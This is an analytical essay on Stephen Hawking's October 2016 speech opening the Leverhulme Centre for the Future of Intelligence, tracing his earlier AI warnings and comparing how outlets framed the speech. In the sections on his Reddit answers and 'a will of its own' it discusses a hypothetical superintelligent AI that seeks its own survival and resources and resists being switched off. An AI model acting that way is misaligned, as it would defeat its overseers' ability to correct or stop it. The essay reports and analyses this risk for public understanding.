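# The Guardian's coverage of Stephen Hawking's speech at the Leverhulme Centre launch, October 2016

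## Hawking's warnings about AI and the founding of the centre, 2014 to 2015

On 19 October 2016 the physicist Stephen Hawking opened the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre in Cambridge that studies artificial intelligence (AI) and its consequences. He told the audience that powerful AI would prove "either the best, or the worst thing, ever to happen to humanity", as the transcript in the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* records. The Guardian and other outlets reported the speech, and a common reading was that Hawking had softened his view. Silicon UK's *AI Is 'Either The Best Or The Worst Thing' For Humanity* said he "seems to have mellowed". Whether he had depends on his earlier statements, which included much more than his famous remark about the end of the human race.

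### The Independent article, May 2014

In May 2014 the newspaper the Independent published *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, which Hawking wrote with three co-authors. They were Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had co-written the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, and two MIT physicists, Max Tegmark and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek. Russell was the only one of the four who worked on AI professionally, but the newspaper put Hawking's name in the headline and named the other three at the foot of the page.

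The Hollywood film *Transcendence*, with Johnny Depp, prompted the article. The four worried that audiences would dismiss intelligent machines as science fiction, which they thought might be the worst mistake in history. They described the progress of the previous few years (self-driving cars, a computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, assistants such as Siri) and expected far more in the coming decades. Because everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence, they argued, nobody can predict what people might do once AI magnifies that intelligence, but they expected most people to wish for an end to war, disease and poverty. They thought the creation of AI would be the biggest event in human history, and that it might also be the last.

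They grouped the risks by how soon they might arrive. The most immediate was weapons that choose and kill their own targets, which the United Nations and Human Rights Watch already wanted a treaty to ban. In the medium term, AI might bring both great wealth and great dislocation to the economy. The longer-term risk was superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. They argued that such a machine is possible because no law of physics prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than those in a human brain. It could then repeatedly improve its own design, a process that the mathematician Irving Good had described in 1965. The result might outwit financial markets and human leaders and build weapons that people could not understand. They wrote that the effect of AI depends in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term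 on whether anyone can.

The four wanted more research. They argued that humanity would hardly answer a message from aliens due to arrive in a few decades by saying it would leave the lights on, yet it was treating AI in roughly this way. They wrote that AI was "potentially the best or worst thing to happen to humanity in history", but that few people outside a handful of non-profit institutes were doing serious research on this prospect. Wei's *We should take Skynet seriously* quotes another version of the text, in American spelling, with the phrase "the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity", which is even closer to Hawking's words in 2016.

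The best-or-worst line was therefore in print more than two years before the launch, in an article that gave the benefits their own paragraph ahead of the dangers. The technology site io9 ran its report under the headline *Stephen Hawking Says A.I. Could Be Our 'Worst Mistake In History'*. The article had used that phrase for dismissing the idea of intelligent machines, but the headline applied it to AI itself. The text below the headline did mention that the benefits could be huge. This is a small, clear case of framing, the choice of what a report puts first, quotes and leaves out, which guides how readers understand an event.

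One of the institutes in the article, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), was at Hawking's own university, Cambridge. It dates from 2012, when the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set out to direct some of the university's intellectual resources towards human survival. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of civilisation. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's executive director, defined the term slightly more broadly in an interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, to include anything that would permanently and drastically reduce humanity's potential to flourish.

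AI was among the risks CSER planned to study from the start, along with biotechnology, nanotechnology and extreme climate change. When the University of Cambridge reported the founders' plan in 2012, Price and Tallinn gave much the same argument that Hawking and his co-authors would give two years later. Since matter can think in a human brain, it seemed irresponsible to them to assume that computers would never reach that level. They thought the critical point would come when computers could write programs as well as people can. Price argued that a clever machine could do harm without wishing to. He compared this to the decline of gorillas, which are dying out because humans control the environment and arrange it to suit themselves, although humans have no particular hostility to them. Both men stressed how uncertain all this was, and took the uncertainty as a reason to find out more. Price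 also worried that serious researchers would avoid the subject if it sounded too much like science fiction, which he thought would itself be dangerous.

Moss (2014), in a notice for Cambridge's philosophy faculty on 6 May, pointed out that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the advisory board of CSER, the institute recommended in the Independent article. Three of the article's four authors were therefore asking for the kind of work that a body they advised hoped to do. This does not make their complaint about neglect wrong. If anything, the article overstated the existing effort, since CSER's first postdoctoral researchers did not start until September 2015, according to CSER's *About us*.

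### The BBC interview, December 2014

Hawking became known for dire warnings about AI after telling the BBC on 2 December 2014 that it could end mankind. He had motor neurone disease and spoke through a computer, for which Intel had just built a new system. The British firm SwiftKey had contributed software that learned from how he wrote and suggested the next word. According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he gave the warning in reply to a question about this upgrade, which used a basic form of AI. The interviewer, Rory Cellan-Jones, confirmed in the BBC's *Does AI really threaten the future of the human race?* that SwiftKey's work was the reason he asked about AI. *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, a specialist's reply to the interview, describes a broader question about how far engineers had come towards creating AI.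 The accounts are broadly consistent if the speech software led to a general question.

Gulf News' *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence 'could spell end of human race'* printed Hawking's answer in its original order. He first said that existing, primitive forms of AI "have proved very useful", but then warned that the development of full AI "could spell the end of the human race." He briefly gave the same reason as in May, that such an AI would take off on its own and redesign itself ever faster, and humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete.

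The BBC's own report reversed the order, opening with the threat to human existence and paraphrasing the remark about usefulness several paragraphs later. Its headline mentioned only the warning. Associated Press' *Hawking* (2014) did much the same, with the end of mankind in the headline and the useful "primitive forms" in the second paragraph. The Independent's *Stephen Hawking* left out the useful part, which is a little odd, given that the newspaper had published the longer argument in May and went on to quote from it. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking*, a short video clip titled "AI could spell end of the human race", had a more balanced summary, which said that Hawking saw many benefits in new technology as well as some risks.

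The headlines about Hawking's BBC interview accurately reported his answer on advanced AI. They left out his remark that the AI of 2014, the sort that guesses the next word, was useful, and readers lost something by that. But he told the BBC nothing hopeful about full AI, which made the interview darker than the May article, in which he and his co-authors had talked of using it to end war and poverty.

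Specialists were quick to object. Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot, told the BBC that humans would stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time", though he granted that nobody could know whether a machine cleverer than people would help them, ignore them or destroy them. Ben Medlock, SwiftKey's co-founder, welcomed Hawking's intervention but advised strong scepticism about any talk that full AI was imminent, since the field had been over-optimistic since Alan Turing. *Fear artificial stupidity*, by a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, went further, arguing that computers will never match the whole of the human mind because they lack understanding, consciousness and mathematical insight. It warned instead about weapons too stupid to be trusted with a decision to fire.

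Medlock's objection is about timing, and Hawking had given the BBC no date, so both could be right. The objection in *Fear artificial stupidity* would, if sound, rule out a machine that matches people in everything. Whether it would also remove the danger is less clear, because a machine might outmanoeuvre people without understanding or feeling anything, and the May article had based its case on what such a machine could do.

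In Archives of IT's *Rory Cellan-Jones* (2021), Cellan-Jones recalled that people who knew more about AI than Hawking had found the remark "slightly hysterical", and that he had more or less agreed with them at first. He became less sure after hearing the case from Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who had joined Hawking in making it seven months before the interview.

### The Reddit answers, October 2015

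Early in 2015 Hawking signed an open letter on AI along with the entrepreneur Elon Musk and many researchers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, had drafted it after a conference in Puerto Rico that CSER helped to organise. The letter asked for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial" and did not predict doom. That summer it was the topic of a public question-and-answer session on Reddit, which Darrow (2015) announced on 27 July in *Here's your chance to ask super-genius Stephen Hawking (almost) anything*.

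Such sessions usually run live, but this one could not because of the time Hawking needed to write. In the introduction to Hawking's *Science AMA Series* (2023), an archived copy, the moderators explained that readers would post questions and vote on them, and that Hawking would then choose which to answer. More than 9,000 questions came in within a week. CNNMoney's *Stephen Hawking answers questions on Reddit AMA* reported that he answered 11, a little over two months later. The format matters for understanding his views because he picked the questions and had weeks to write, whereas in the BBC interview he had replied to a reporter's question about AI in the middle of a conversation about his voice and the internet.

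*Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprints the six exchanges that dealt with AI. The first questioner, who taught the subject, always ended up having what he or she called "The Terminator Conversation" with the class. The teacher complained that news reports kept presenting Hawking and Musk as believers in evil AI, although the letter they had signed contained nothing of the sort. Hawking agreed that "media often misrepresent what is actually said." He named no outlet, and there is little reason to think he meant the BBC in particular. He then restated the argument in a form that was harder to sensationalise.

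"The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence", Hawking wrote. A superintelligent AI would be extremely good at achieving its goals, and people would be in trouble if those goals differed from their own. He asked readers to imagine that they were in charge of a green hydroelectric project and that there was an anthill in the valley they were about to flood. The ants would drown even though the readers did not hate them. Price made the same point with gorillas.

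A later questioner, a biologist, asked why an AI would compete for resources when, unlike living things, it had not evolved to do so. Hawking agreed that a designed AI can in principle have any goals. But he drew on an argument by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro that a system is more likely to reach any goal if it continues to exist and has more resources. A sufficiently intelligent AI would therefore probably come to seek both as a means to its goal, and it might take resources that people were using. The argument doesn't depend on evolved instinct or ill will, but it does assume that the designers have not managed to build in a limit on how the system pursues its goal. Hawking wanted research into questions such as how to build such a limit.

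Hawking made the best-or-worst remark when a recent graduate in AI asked whether the warnings were about current systems or the distant future. He replied that they were about the distant future, and told readers not to trust anyone who claimed to know whether human-level AI would arrive in their lifetime. When it did arrive, he said, it was "likely to be either the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity". He said researchers should aim for beneficial intelligence instead of intelligence for its own sake, and should start at once because learning how might take decades.

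Hawking was more pessimistic about how wealth would be shared than about the machines themselves. He wrote that if machines came to produce everything, everyone could live in leisure or most people could end up poor, depending on who got the proceeds, and that the trend so far seemed to be towards the second outcome.

### The Leverhulme grant, December 2015

Cambridge announced the new centre on 3 December 2015, less than two months after the Reddit answers. The Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity that had called for "bold, disruptive thinking", funded it with a £10 million grant. The University of Cambridge's *The future of intelligence* named Huw Price as director and Zoubin Ghahramani, a professor of information engineering who worked on machine learning, as deputy director. Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh had developed the winning proposal at CSER, with help from the university's humanities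 research centre, CRASSH, but CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) specified that the result would be "a stand-alone centre".

Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, gave the fullest explanation of why Cambridge should have a second centre when CSER already worked on AI. Like CSER's AI work, the new centre would focus on the safe and beneficial development of AI over the long term, but its remit would extend beyond catastrophe and superintelligence to nearer problems such as autonomous weapons, and to philosophical questions about the opportunities as well as the dangers. The second reason was that the ten-year grant would pay for about ten new postdoctoral posts, so that talented people could expect to make a career in a field that had so far depended on short-term funding.

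Cambridge led the four universities that took part. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was in charge of Oxford's share, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London's, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley's. Russell had already co-written the article in which he complained of too little research, and had advised the institute where the proposal took shape. He now joined the centre that would do some of the research.

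The announcement also credited Russell with the phrase "the biggest event in human history", which had appeared in the Independent article, and presented Hawking as agreeing, using his line about the best or worst thing, which he had written for Reddit in October. Cambridge was therefore using that line to justify the centre more than ten months before Hawking opened it. Business Insider's story on the grant, *Cambridge University is opening a £10 million centre*, repeated what Hawking had told the BBC the previous December about the end of the human race.

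## The speech of 19 October 2016 and how it compares with earlier statements

Hawking's speech at the launch was about 400 words long. The University of Cambridge printed a transcript below its report of the evening, and the centre posted the same text with a recording, *LCFI Launch* (Hawking, 2016). Hawking took much of the speech, in places word for word, from the article he had written with Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek in 2014, so his changes are fairly easy to see.

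### What Hawking said

Hawking began with a joke. He said that people spend a great deal of time studying history, which is "mostly the history of stupidity", so it was a welcome change that some were now studying the future of intelligence. He had also mentioned human stupidity in June, when he told the interviewer Larry King that people had "certainly not become less greedy or less stupid", as The Jakarta Post (2016) reported.

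Hawking then said that intelligence had produced everything civilisation has achieved, from mastering fire and growing food to understanding the cosmos. He believed there was "no deep difference" between what a biological brain and a computer can achieve, and said that computers can therefore, in theory, emulate human intelligence and exceed it.

Hawking pointed to self-driving cars and a computer's win at the board game Go as signs of what was to come. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, had beaten the champion Lee Sedol that March. He said that enormous sums were being invested in the technology, and that its achievements so far would surely seem small beside those of the coming decades. Both examples show a machine doing well at one task that people find hard, so they are good evidence that the field was moving fast but weaker evidence that a single machine would come to do everything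 a person can.

Hawking then turned to the benefits. He said nobody can predict what people might achieve once AI amplifies their minds, but perhaps they could undo some of the damage industrialisation had done to the natural world, and surely they would aim to eradicate disease and poverty. Success in creating AI could be the biggest event in the history of civilisation, he said, but it could also be the last unless people learned how to avoid the risks. He named powerful autonomous weapons, new ways for the few to oppress the many, great disruption to the economy and, in the future, an AI with "a will of its own" that conflicts with human will.

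Hawking summed up by saying that powerful AI would turn out to be the best thing in human history or the worst, and added, "We do not yet know which." He said this was why he and a few others had called for more research in 2014, and that he was very glad someone had been listening. He called the centre's research crucial to the future of civilisation and the species, and wished the researchers luck.

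### Whether computers can exceed human intelligence

Hawking's claim that computers can exceed human intelligence, as well as emulate it, does not follow from what he said just before it. If brains and computers can achieve the same things, a computer can do whatever a brain does, but that is no reason to think it could do more. Hawking also needed to assume that a physical system could be more intelligent than the human brain.

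Hawking and his co-authors had already argued in 2014 that no physical law prevents particles from computing better than those in a brain. The university's report of the launch gave a more concrete reason, that machines would be free of the brain's limited memory and slow biochemical processing. On Reddit in 2015, in an answer that Tegmark reprinted, Hawking had pointed out that humans evolved to be cleverer than their ape-like ancestors and that Einstein was cleverer than his parents. These examples show that something can surpass what produced it, but not that computers will surpass humans.

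Hawking had given a fuller version of the argument in May 2015, in a talk at a Google conference outside London that Tegmark noted in *Hawking AI speech* (2015). According to a rough transcript on a blog, *Making AI Could Be the Biggest and Last Event in Human History* (2021), he saw no qualitative difference between an earthworm's brain and a computer, and believed evolution implies that there is none between an earthworm's brain and a human's either. He concluded that computers could in principle emulate human intelligence "or even better it". The passage recurs almost unchanged in *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*, a chapter of the book published after his death in 2018, so the transcript is probably accurate for this passage.

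The earthworm comparison strengthens the argument. If worms and people differ only in degree, human intelligence is one point on a scale, and there is no obvious reason for the scale to stop there. The claim about evolution is the weak point, because small steps also took animals from walking to flying, and most people would call that a difference in kind.

Other scientists reject the premise. Roger Penrose, the Oxford mathematician who worked with Hawking on the physics of black holes, argues that consciousness lets people do something no computer could. He allows that someone might one day build a conscious device from inanimate materials, but thinks it would not be a computer in today's sense. If Penrose is right, Hawking's inference fails for computers, but his worry might still be justified, because another kind of device could outdo people. A computer might also surpass people at strategy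 or weapons design without being conscious, unless those tasks require consciousness.

Hawking also gave the Cambridge audience no date for any of this, saying only that it was possible "in theory". In May 2015 he had expected computers to overtake humans within the next 100 years, according to CIO's *Zeitgeist 2015*.

### What Hawking kept, cut and added

Four sentences from the 2014 article by Hawking and his co-authors reappeared in the speech with small changes.

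| Subject | Article, May 2014 | Speech, October 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Achievements so far | "will probably pale against what the coming decades will bring" | "will surely pale against what the coming decades will bring" |
| Success in creating AI | "would be the biggest event in human history" | "could be the biggest event in the history of our civilisation" |
| The danger | "might also be the last, unless we learn how to avoid the risks" | "could also be the last, unless we learn how to avoid the risks" |
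| The outcome | "potentially the best or worst thing to happen to humanity in history" | "either the best, or the worst thing, ever to happen to humanity" |

In 2016 Hawking was more certain than in his earlier statements that progress would continue and that its outcome would be extreme, but less certain that creating AI would be the biggest event of all.

The balance between benefits and dangers changed more than the wording. By a rough count, the four authors wrote about 60 words on the benefits and about 200 on the dangers in 2014, while Hawking's Cambridge speech had nearly 90 on the benefits and about 65 on the dangers. Listeners therefore had reason to think he sounded more hopeful, but most of the difference comes from his cutting a single passage of about 130 words on machines that repeatedly improve their own design.

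This intelligence explosion was the core of the 2014 case for worrying about the long term. The speech probably left it out only because a short opening address has little room for Irving Good and the singularity. Hawking is unlikely to have stopped believing in it. In an interview with Larry King less than four months before the launch, he said that once machines can evolve themselves, "we cannot predict whether their goals will be the same as ours," according to GeekWire, a technology news site. He also said that a rogue AI could be difficult to stop.

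Hawking also dropped the complaint that hardly anyone was doing serious research, which would have been odd at the opening of a £10 million research centre. Instead, he thanked those who had listened. He left war off the list of evils that people might use AI to end, without explaining why.

Hawking's hope that AI could help repair the damage of industrialisation was new, but it fits his other concerns at the time. He had told King that pollution had got worse over the previous six years. His warning that AI might help the few oppress the many was also new, although he and his co-authors had already written in 2014 that AI's short-term effect depends on who controls it.

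Hawking had, if anything, become gloomier about the economy. In 2014 he and his co-authors, drawing on Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee's book *The Second Machine Age*, expected "both great wealth and great dislocation". In the Google talk he even said that automation might bring prosperity and equality. By the time of the Reddit answers he thought technology was driving inequality ever higher, and in Cambridge he mentioned only the disruption, listing it among the dangers.

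### An AI with a will of its own

Hawking's remark that an AI could develop a will in conflict with ours is hard to reconcile with what he had written on Reddit a year earlier. There he had said that the real risk was competence and not malice, and had agreed with a biologist that people should avoid anthropomorphising AI. An AI with such a will sounds much more like the rebellious robots in films, and IBTimes UK's *Stephen Hawking is really worried about artificial intelligence* described the conflict as "Terminator style".

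In the same answer to the biologist, Hawking had used Omohundro's argument that an AI would probably seek survival and resources whatever its goal. That could set the machine against people who wanted to switch it off, even if nobody had programmed it to resist. More charitably, then, "a will of its own" may simply be a short way of putting this to an audience. The posthumous chapter contains both the remark about the will and the one about competence, a few paragraphs apart. But the chapter is largely a patchwork of his earlier texts, so this shows little more than that whoever assembled it saw no contradiction.

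The charitable reading is probably right, but Hawking's choice of words still matters because rebellion and competence call for different precautions. People who fear that a machine will rebel might look for signs of hostility. Even a perfectly obedient machine, though, could do damage by competently pursuing a badly chosen goal, and preventing that means choosing the goal well and limiting how the machine pursues it. Hawking had explained this clearly on Reddit, but in Cambridge he gave reporters a phrase that suggested rebellion.

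### "Potentially", "likely" and "will"

Hawking seems to have become steadily more confident that the outcome of AI would be extreme. In 2014 he described AI as "potentially" the best or worst thing, both in the Independent and in the American text that Wei quotes. In October 2015 he said it was "likely to be" one or the other, and a year later he said it "will be".

Hawking's claim was firmer in 2016 than in 2014, but it did not grow steadily firmer over time. In his Google talk of May 2015, five months before he wrote "likely", he had already said that superintelligent AI "would be either the best or the worst thing ever" for humanity. In Lisbon in 2017, he said only that AI "could be" the biggest event in the history of civilisation, or the worst, as Detrick reported in *Stephen Hawking Isn’t Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty or Kill* (2017).

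The kind of AI Hawking referred to also changed. In May 2015 it was superintelligent AI, on Reddit it was human-level AI and anything beyond it, and in Cambridge it was "powerful" AI, which could mean something much less capable. A superintelligence might well be the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity, but it is harder to be certain of this about any AI that is merely powerful.

A single verb in a ceremonial speech is only limited evidence of how certain Hawking was, however. He said that creating AI *could* be the biggest event in the history of civilisation, and moments later that powerful AI *will* be the best or worst thing ever. Taken literally, the later statement leaves little room for the doubt in the earlier one.

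None of this supports Silicon UK's impression that Hawking had mellowed. He had already weighed AI's benefits against its dangers in the 2014 article, the Google talk and the Reddit answers. The speech contrasts mainly with his December 2014 remark to the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", and VICE News' *Even Stephen Hawking is unsure about what AI means for us* made this comparison. But he did not retract that remark, and it is consistent with what he said in Cambridge, where he again warned that AI could be the last event in the history of civilisation. He also presented the speech as a continuation of his earlier view, giving his uncertainty about the outcome as the reason for the call he had made in 2014.

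### An either/or of extremes

TechRadar's *AI could bring the best of times, the worst of times* described Hawking as sitting "on the proverbial fence". That fits his tone, since he gave the best and worst outcomes equal weight and declined to choose between them. But he took it as settled that one of the two would happen.

The two questions are how likely AI is to have an extreme effect on humanity and, if it does, how likely that effect is to be good. "Potentially" leaves the first probability open, "likely" makes it high and "will" makes the extreme effect certain. "We do not yet know which" is about the second probability, which Hawking never put a figure on. Mellowing would mean thinking a good outcome more likely, or perhaps an extreme effect less likely. In Cambridge he expressed more certainty than in 2014 that the effect would be extreme, and he did not change his position on whether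 it would be good.

The notation also shows why Hawking's even-handed tone suited the occasion. Suppose research raises *p* by a small amount *d*, and let *G* and *B* be the values of the best and worst outcomes. The expected gain is *q* × *d* × (*G* − *B*), which does not depend on *p*. An optimist and a pessimist who agree on the other quantities should therefore value the centre's work equally, so Hawking could call it crucial without taking a side. His claim did require *q* to be reasonably high, because the gain shrinks if AI will probably be neither wonderful nor terrible.

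Many middling outcomes are possible. AI might put many people out of work, cure some diseases and leave society otherwise recognisable. Rollo Carpenter described another outcome to the BBC in 2014, saying that a superior machine might ignore people and leave them sidelined. International Business Times compared the speech with a White House forecast from the week before that AI could take Americans' jobs, and called Hawking's expectation "a little more extreme". Maggie Boden, an AI pioneer from the University of Sussex who also spoke at the launch, said the grave dangers lay in AI's limitations, which people might overlook if they used it uncritically.

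Hawking's own list doesn't fit well with a choice between best and worst. He said that AI would bring dangers "alongside the benefits", so he expected both. A world that had eradicated disease while a few people oppressed the rest would be hard to call either the best or the worst outcome. He could reply that he meant the final balance, after machines had become much more capable than people. An intelligence explosion would be a reason to expect an extreme balance, because if machines improve themselves until nobody can control them, their goals will shape everything that follows, for good or ill. Hawking and his co-authors gave this reason in 2014, when they wrote only "potentially", but he left it out in Cambridge, where he said "will".

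## How the Guardian and other outlets reported the launch

This account of the Guardian's report relies on what other publications attributed to it. Business Insider India's *Stephen Hawking hailed a new AI research centre* (2016) cited the Guardian for Hawking's best-or-worst line and for his praise of the centre as "crucial to the future of our civilisation and our species". Silicon UK cited the newspaper for the same praise. The news agency Press Trust of India (PTI) cited it for Hawking's remarks on the benefits of AI, and TechRadar put "Via The Guardian" at the foot of its story without saying which parts it had taken. The Guardian therefore quoted both halves of the best-or-worst line, the praise and at least some of the remarks on benefits. The credits do not show what else the article contained or what it put first.

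### What PTI and Silicon UK made of it

Business Standard published PTI's story on 20 October as *AI may be humanity's greatest disaster* (2016). Its first sentence quoted Hawking's phrase "the worst thing ever to happen to humanity" as a warning and mentioned possible benefits only at the end. Hawking had presented the best and worst outcomes as equal alternatives, but PTI reduced the good one to a concession. The Guardian's article included his whole line, which Business Insider India found there.

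The rest of PTI's story was much milder than its headline. It described Hawking as "quick to highlight the positives", repeated his praise of the centre and ended with his hope of undoing the damage of industrialisation. It quoted none of the dangers he had listed, and mentioned a superintelligence with a will of its own only as one of his older worries. Less than half an hour later, Rediff ran the same text under nearly the same headline, *Artificial intelligence may be humanity's greatest disaster* (2016), so the headline probably came from PTI.

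Silicon UK, by contrast, emphasised Hawking's hopes. It quoted the best-or-worst line in full, then his hopes for AI up to his remark that it could be the biggest event in the history of civilisation. It left out his next sentence, which said that it could also be the last, and the list of dangers that followed, and wrote that Hawking "seems to have mellowed his stance". This was mistaken, because Hawking had expressed much the same hopes and fears in 2014, and he still expressed the fears in this speech. Business Insider India and TechRadar stopped quoting at the same point, but neither concluded that he had changed his mind.

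International Business Times called Hawking's predictions "far more optimistic than his previous doomsday comments", though it also quoted several of the dangers he mentioned. It based this partly on the claim that he had praised the speed of AI research and the money going into it. In the transcript he says only that research is progressing rapidly and that enormous investment is pouring in, which is not obviously praise.

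Its British sister site, IBTimes UK, reported the same speech and described Hawking in the headline as "really worried". Below the report, it listed his earlier statements, including one from January 2016, nine months before the launch, about the threats that people create for themselves. He said that people must recognise and control such dangers, and added, "I'm an optimist, and I believe we can."

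### "Disaster", "perhaps" and "yet"

The Independent, PTI and the Telegraph all used the word "disaster" in their headlines, though Hawking did not use it in Cambridge. The Sri Lankan site Ada Derana reprinted the Telegraph's report as *Stephen Hawking says artificial intelligence could be humanity’s greatest disaster* (2016). The NZ Herald ran almost the same text, which opens with the claim that AI could be "the biggest disaster in humanity's history".

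The word is a fair enough paraphrase of "the worst thing ever to happen to humanity", but it covers only one of Hawking's two outcomes. The Independent handled this better than PTI, with a line under its headline saying that there was an alternative and an opening sentence that made the disaster conditional on bad management. That condition is close to Hawking's own "unless we learn how to avoid the risks".

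Outlets that relied on other outlets' reports were less careful. AI Business, a trade site that rewrote the Independent's report, began by saying that Hawking "confirms the fear raised by many". PACE Today's *Stephen Hawking warns about AI; welcomes new research centre* attributed the paraphrase to Hawking, writing that AI could be "the most disastrous event in human history, said Stephen Hawking".

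The Independent also made one of Hawking's hopes sound more certain than it was. In the transcript he says that "perhaps" people will be able to undo some of the damage done by industrialisation. The Independent ended the previous quotation with an ellipsis and began the next one after "perhaps". AI Business copied the altered sentence and removed the ellipsis, which was the only sign of the cut. Because the Independent exaggerated a benefit here as well as the danger in its headline, hasty shortening is a better explanation than a wish to alarm.

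The NZ Herald, TechRadar, PACE Today and both International Business Times sites left out "yet" when they quoted Hawking's sentence "We do not yet know which." The university's texts all include the word, so these outlets may have shared some other source. The omission is slight, but "yet" connected the sentence to the next one, in which Hawking gave this uncertainty as his reason for wanting research.

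### Six reports compared

*Stephen Hawking opens British artificial intelligence hub* (Guihaire, 2016), a report from Cambridge for the news agency AFP, concentrated on the new centre, as did the London business newspaper City AM. VICE News focused more on Hawking's uncertainty. Together with reports in the Independent, the NZ Herald and Business Insider India, these show how much accounts of the same 400 words could vary.

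| Outlet | Headline or opening | Benefits quoted | Dangers quoted | Space given to the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFP, by Guihaire | Hawking "opens British artificial intelligence hub" | Repair of nature, end of disease and poverty | Weapons, oppression, economic disruption, a hostile will | Most of the report |
| The Independent | AI "could be the greatest disaster in human history" | The same, without "perhaps" | The same, and that AI could be civilisation's last event | Its name and little else |
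| NZ Herald | AI could be "the biggest disaster in humanity's history" (opening) | None directly; disease and poverty in paraphrase | Weapons, oppression, economic disruption, a hostile will | Two sentences |
| City AM | AI research "crucial to the human race" | Amplified minds, repair of nature | Weapons, oppression, and that AI could be civilisation's last event | The opening and about half the report |
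| Business Insider India | Hawking hails the centre as "crucial" | Repair of nature, end of disease and poverty | None from the speech; his 2014 warning to the BBC instead | About half |
| VICE News | "Even Stephen Hawking is unsure" | Only "the biggest event"; the rest in paraphrase | Weapons, oppression | Parts of two paragraphs |

The AFP report is the only one of the six without the best-or-worst line. It still gave readers a fair account, because it quoted the hopes and all four dangers, although it shortened "great disruption" to the economy to "disruption". AFP had used the line earlier that day in a story that Business Standard published as *British artificial intelligence hub opens*, which said that Hawking was due to speak later. Guihaire's longer version probably lost the line when quotations from the speech replaced the advance quotation.

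VICE News put "transform every aspect of our lives" in quotation marks, but the words come from the university press release's paraphrase of Hawking. VICE News also said that he expected AI to help with climate change. Hawking spoke more broadly of damage to the natural world, though climate change is an obvious example. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking - will AI kill or save humankind?* interpreted him in the same way.

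City AM printed what looks like a single continuous quotation from Hawking, with the dangers before the benefits. Hawking had spoken of the benefits first, and the reversed order came from the university.

### The university's publicity

The University of Cambridge (2016) gave reporters the best-or-worst line before Hawking delivered it. Its notice of 18 October announced the next day's launch and quoted the line, along with his remark that the centre's research "will be crucial". At the launch he said that it "is crucial", which makes the advance version easy to recognise. The advance wording appears in AFP's early story and on the centre's home page, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence).

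The notice described the centre as the first of its kind to examine both the risks and the benefits of AI, in the short and the long term. Some outlets reported the opening before Hawking spoke. Business Insider India's *Cambridge has opened a new £10 million research facility* (2016) covered it on 17 October, citing Wired.

On the evening of the speech, the University of Cambridge issued a press release with the best and worst outcomes in its title. It opened by saying that AI could put an end to poverty and disease or "hasten the end of human civilisation". It then quoted Hawking on the dangers before quoting him on what amplified minds might achieve and how AI might repair nature. His sentence about weapons and oppression also appeared as a display quotation.

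The university's framing was therefore a little darker than Hawking's, although its opening sentence put the benefits first. Reporters who led with the danger were partly following that framing, but the release included a full transcript, so they could easily have checked the speech's order and wording. The Long and Short's *'Every aspect of our lives will be transformed'* (2016), in a magazine from the innovation charity Nesta, avoided the problem by reporting mainly on the centre and printing the whole speech underneath.

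### The first projects and the staff

The press release said the centre would begin with seven projects over three years, and named four of them. Business Insider India listed six from the centre's website, while The Sociable's *Stephen Hawking inaugurates artificial intelligence research center at Cambridge* (2016) listed nine, with a short description of each. None explained why the totals differed.

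Several projects on The Sociable's list dealt with questions that governments already faced. One was about how to regulate autonomous weapons, and another was about how AI might affect democratic politics, including who would be accountable for decisions. "Trust and Transparency" aimed at systems that people could inspect and rely on. "Policy and Responsible Innovation" was about how technologists and policymakers should work together.

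Other projects were more philosophical. Researchers would draw on psychology, neuroscience and computer science to ask what general intelligence is. They would also ask whether an AI could be a person, study the ideas of value used in the science of intelligence, and try to map possible breakthroughs and their social effects.

The project closest to Hawking's long-term fear was "The Value Alignment Problem", which sought ways to stop AI systems from inadvertently acting against human values. The word "inadvertently" matters because it matches what he had written on Reddit about competence and malice. The project seldom appeared in reports that quoted his phrase about a hostile will, though it would have given readers a better idea of the technical problem.

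Stephen Cave, the centre's executive director, told AFP that the task was to ensure that intelligent systems "have goals aligned with human values", and that people needed to be very sure such systems were trustworthy before delegating important decisions to them. His comments were also more hopeful than most of the headlines. He said AI need not replace people but could help them make better decisions on better evidence, and might be "liberating" if managed well.

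Cave, a writer, philosopher and former diplomat, had been in the post only since the summer. University of Cambridge's *Award winning writer will oversee Artificial Intelligence research collaboration* (2016) announced his arrival on 4 July. He told Business Insider that the core team had about 15 members and that the centre was starting to recruit about 12 postdoctoral researchers for the first year. Not all of them would work in Cambridge. Business Insider India added that the centre would eventually have its own building on Mill Lane, in central Cambridge.

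Zoubin Ghahramani, Huw Price's deputy, introduced Hawking's talk. Adrian Weller led the work on trust and transparency, according to the University of Cambridge's *Zoubin Ghahramani and Adrian Weller involved with the Centre for the Future* (2016). Maggie Boden and Martin Rees, one of CSER's founders, sat on the new centre's advisory board.

In the press release, Boden praised AI for its practical uses and for advancing the sciences of mind and life, then warned of the dangers of "uncritical use". AFP changed this to say that AI, if misused, "presents grave dangers". Misuse suggests bad intentions, but Boden meant that well-meaning people might trust a system with something it does badly.

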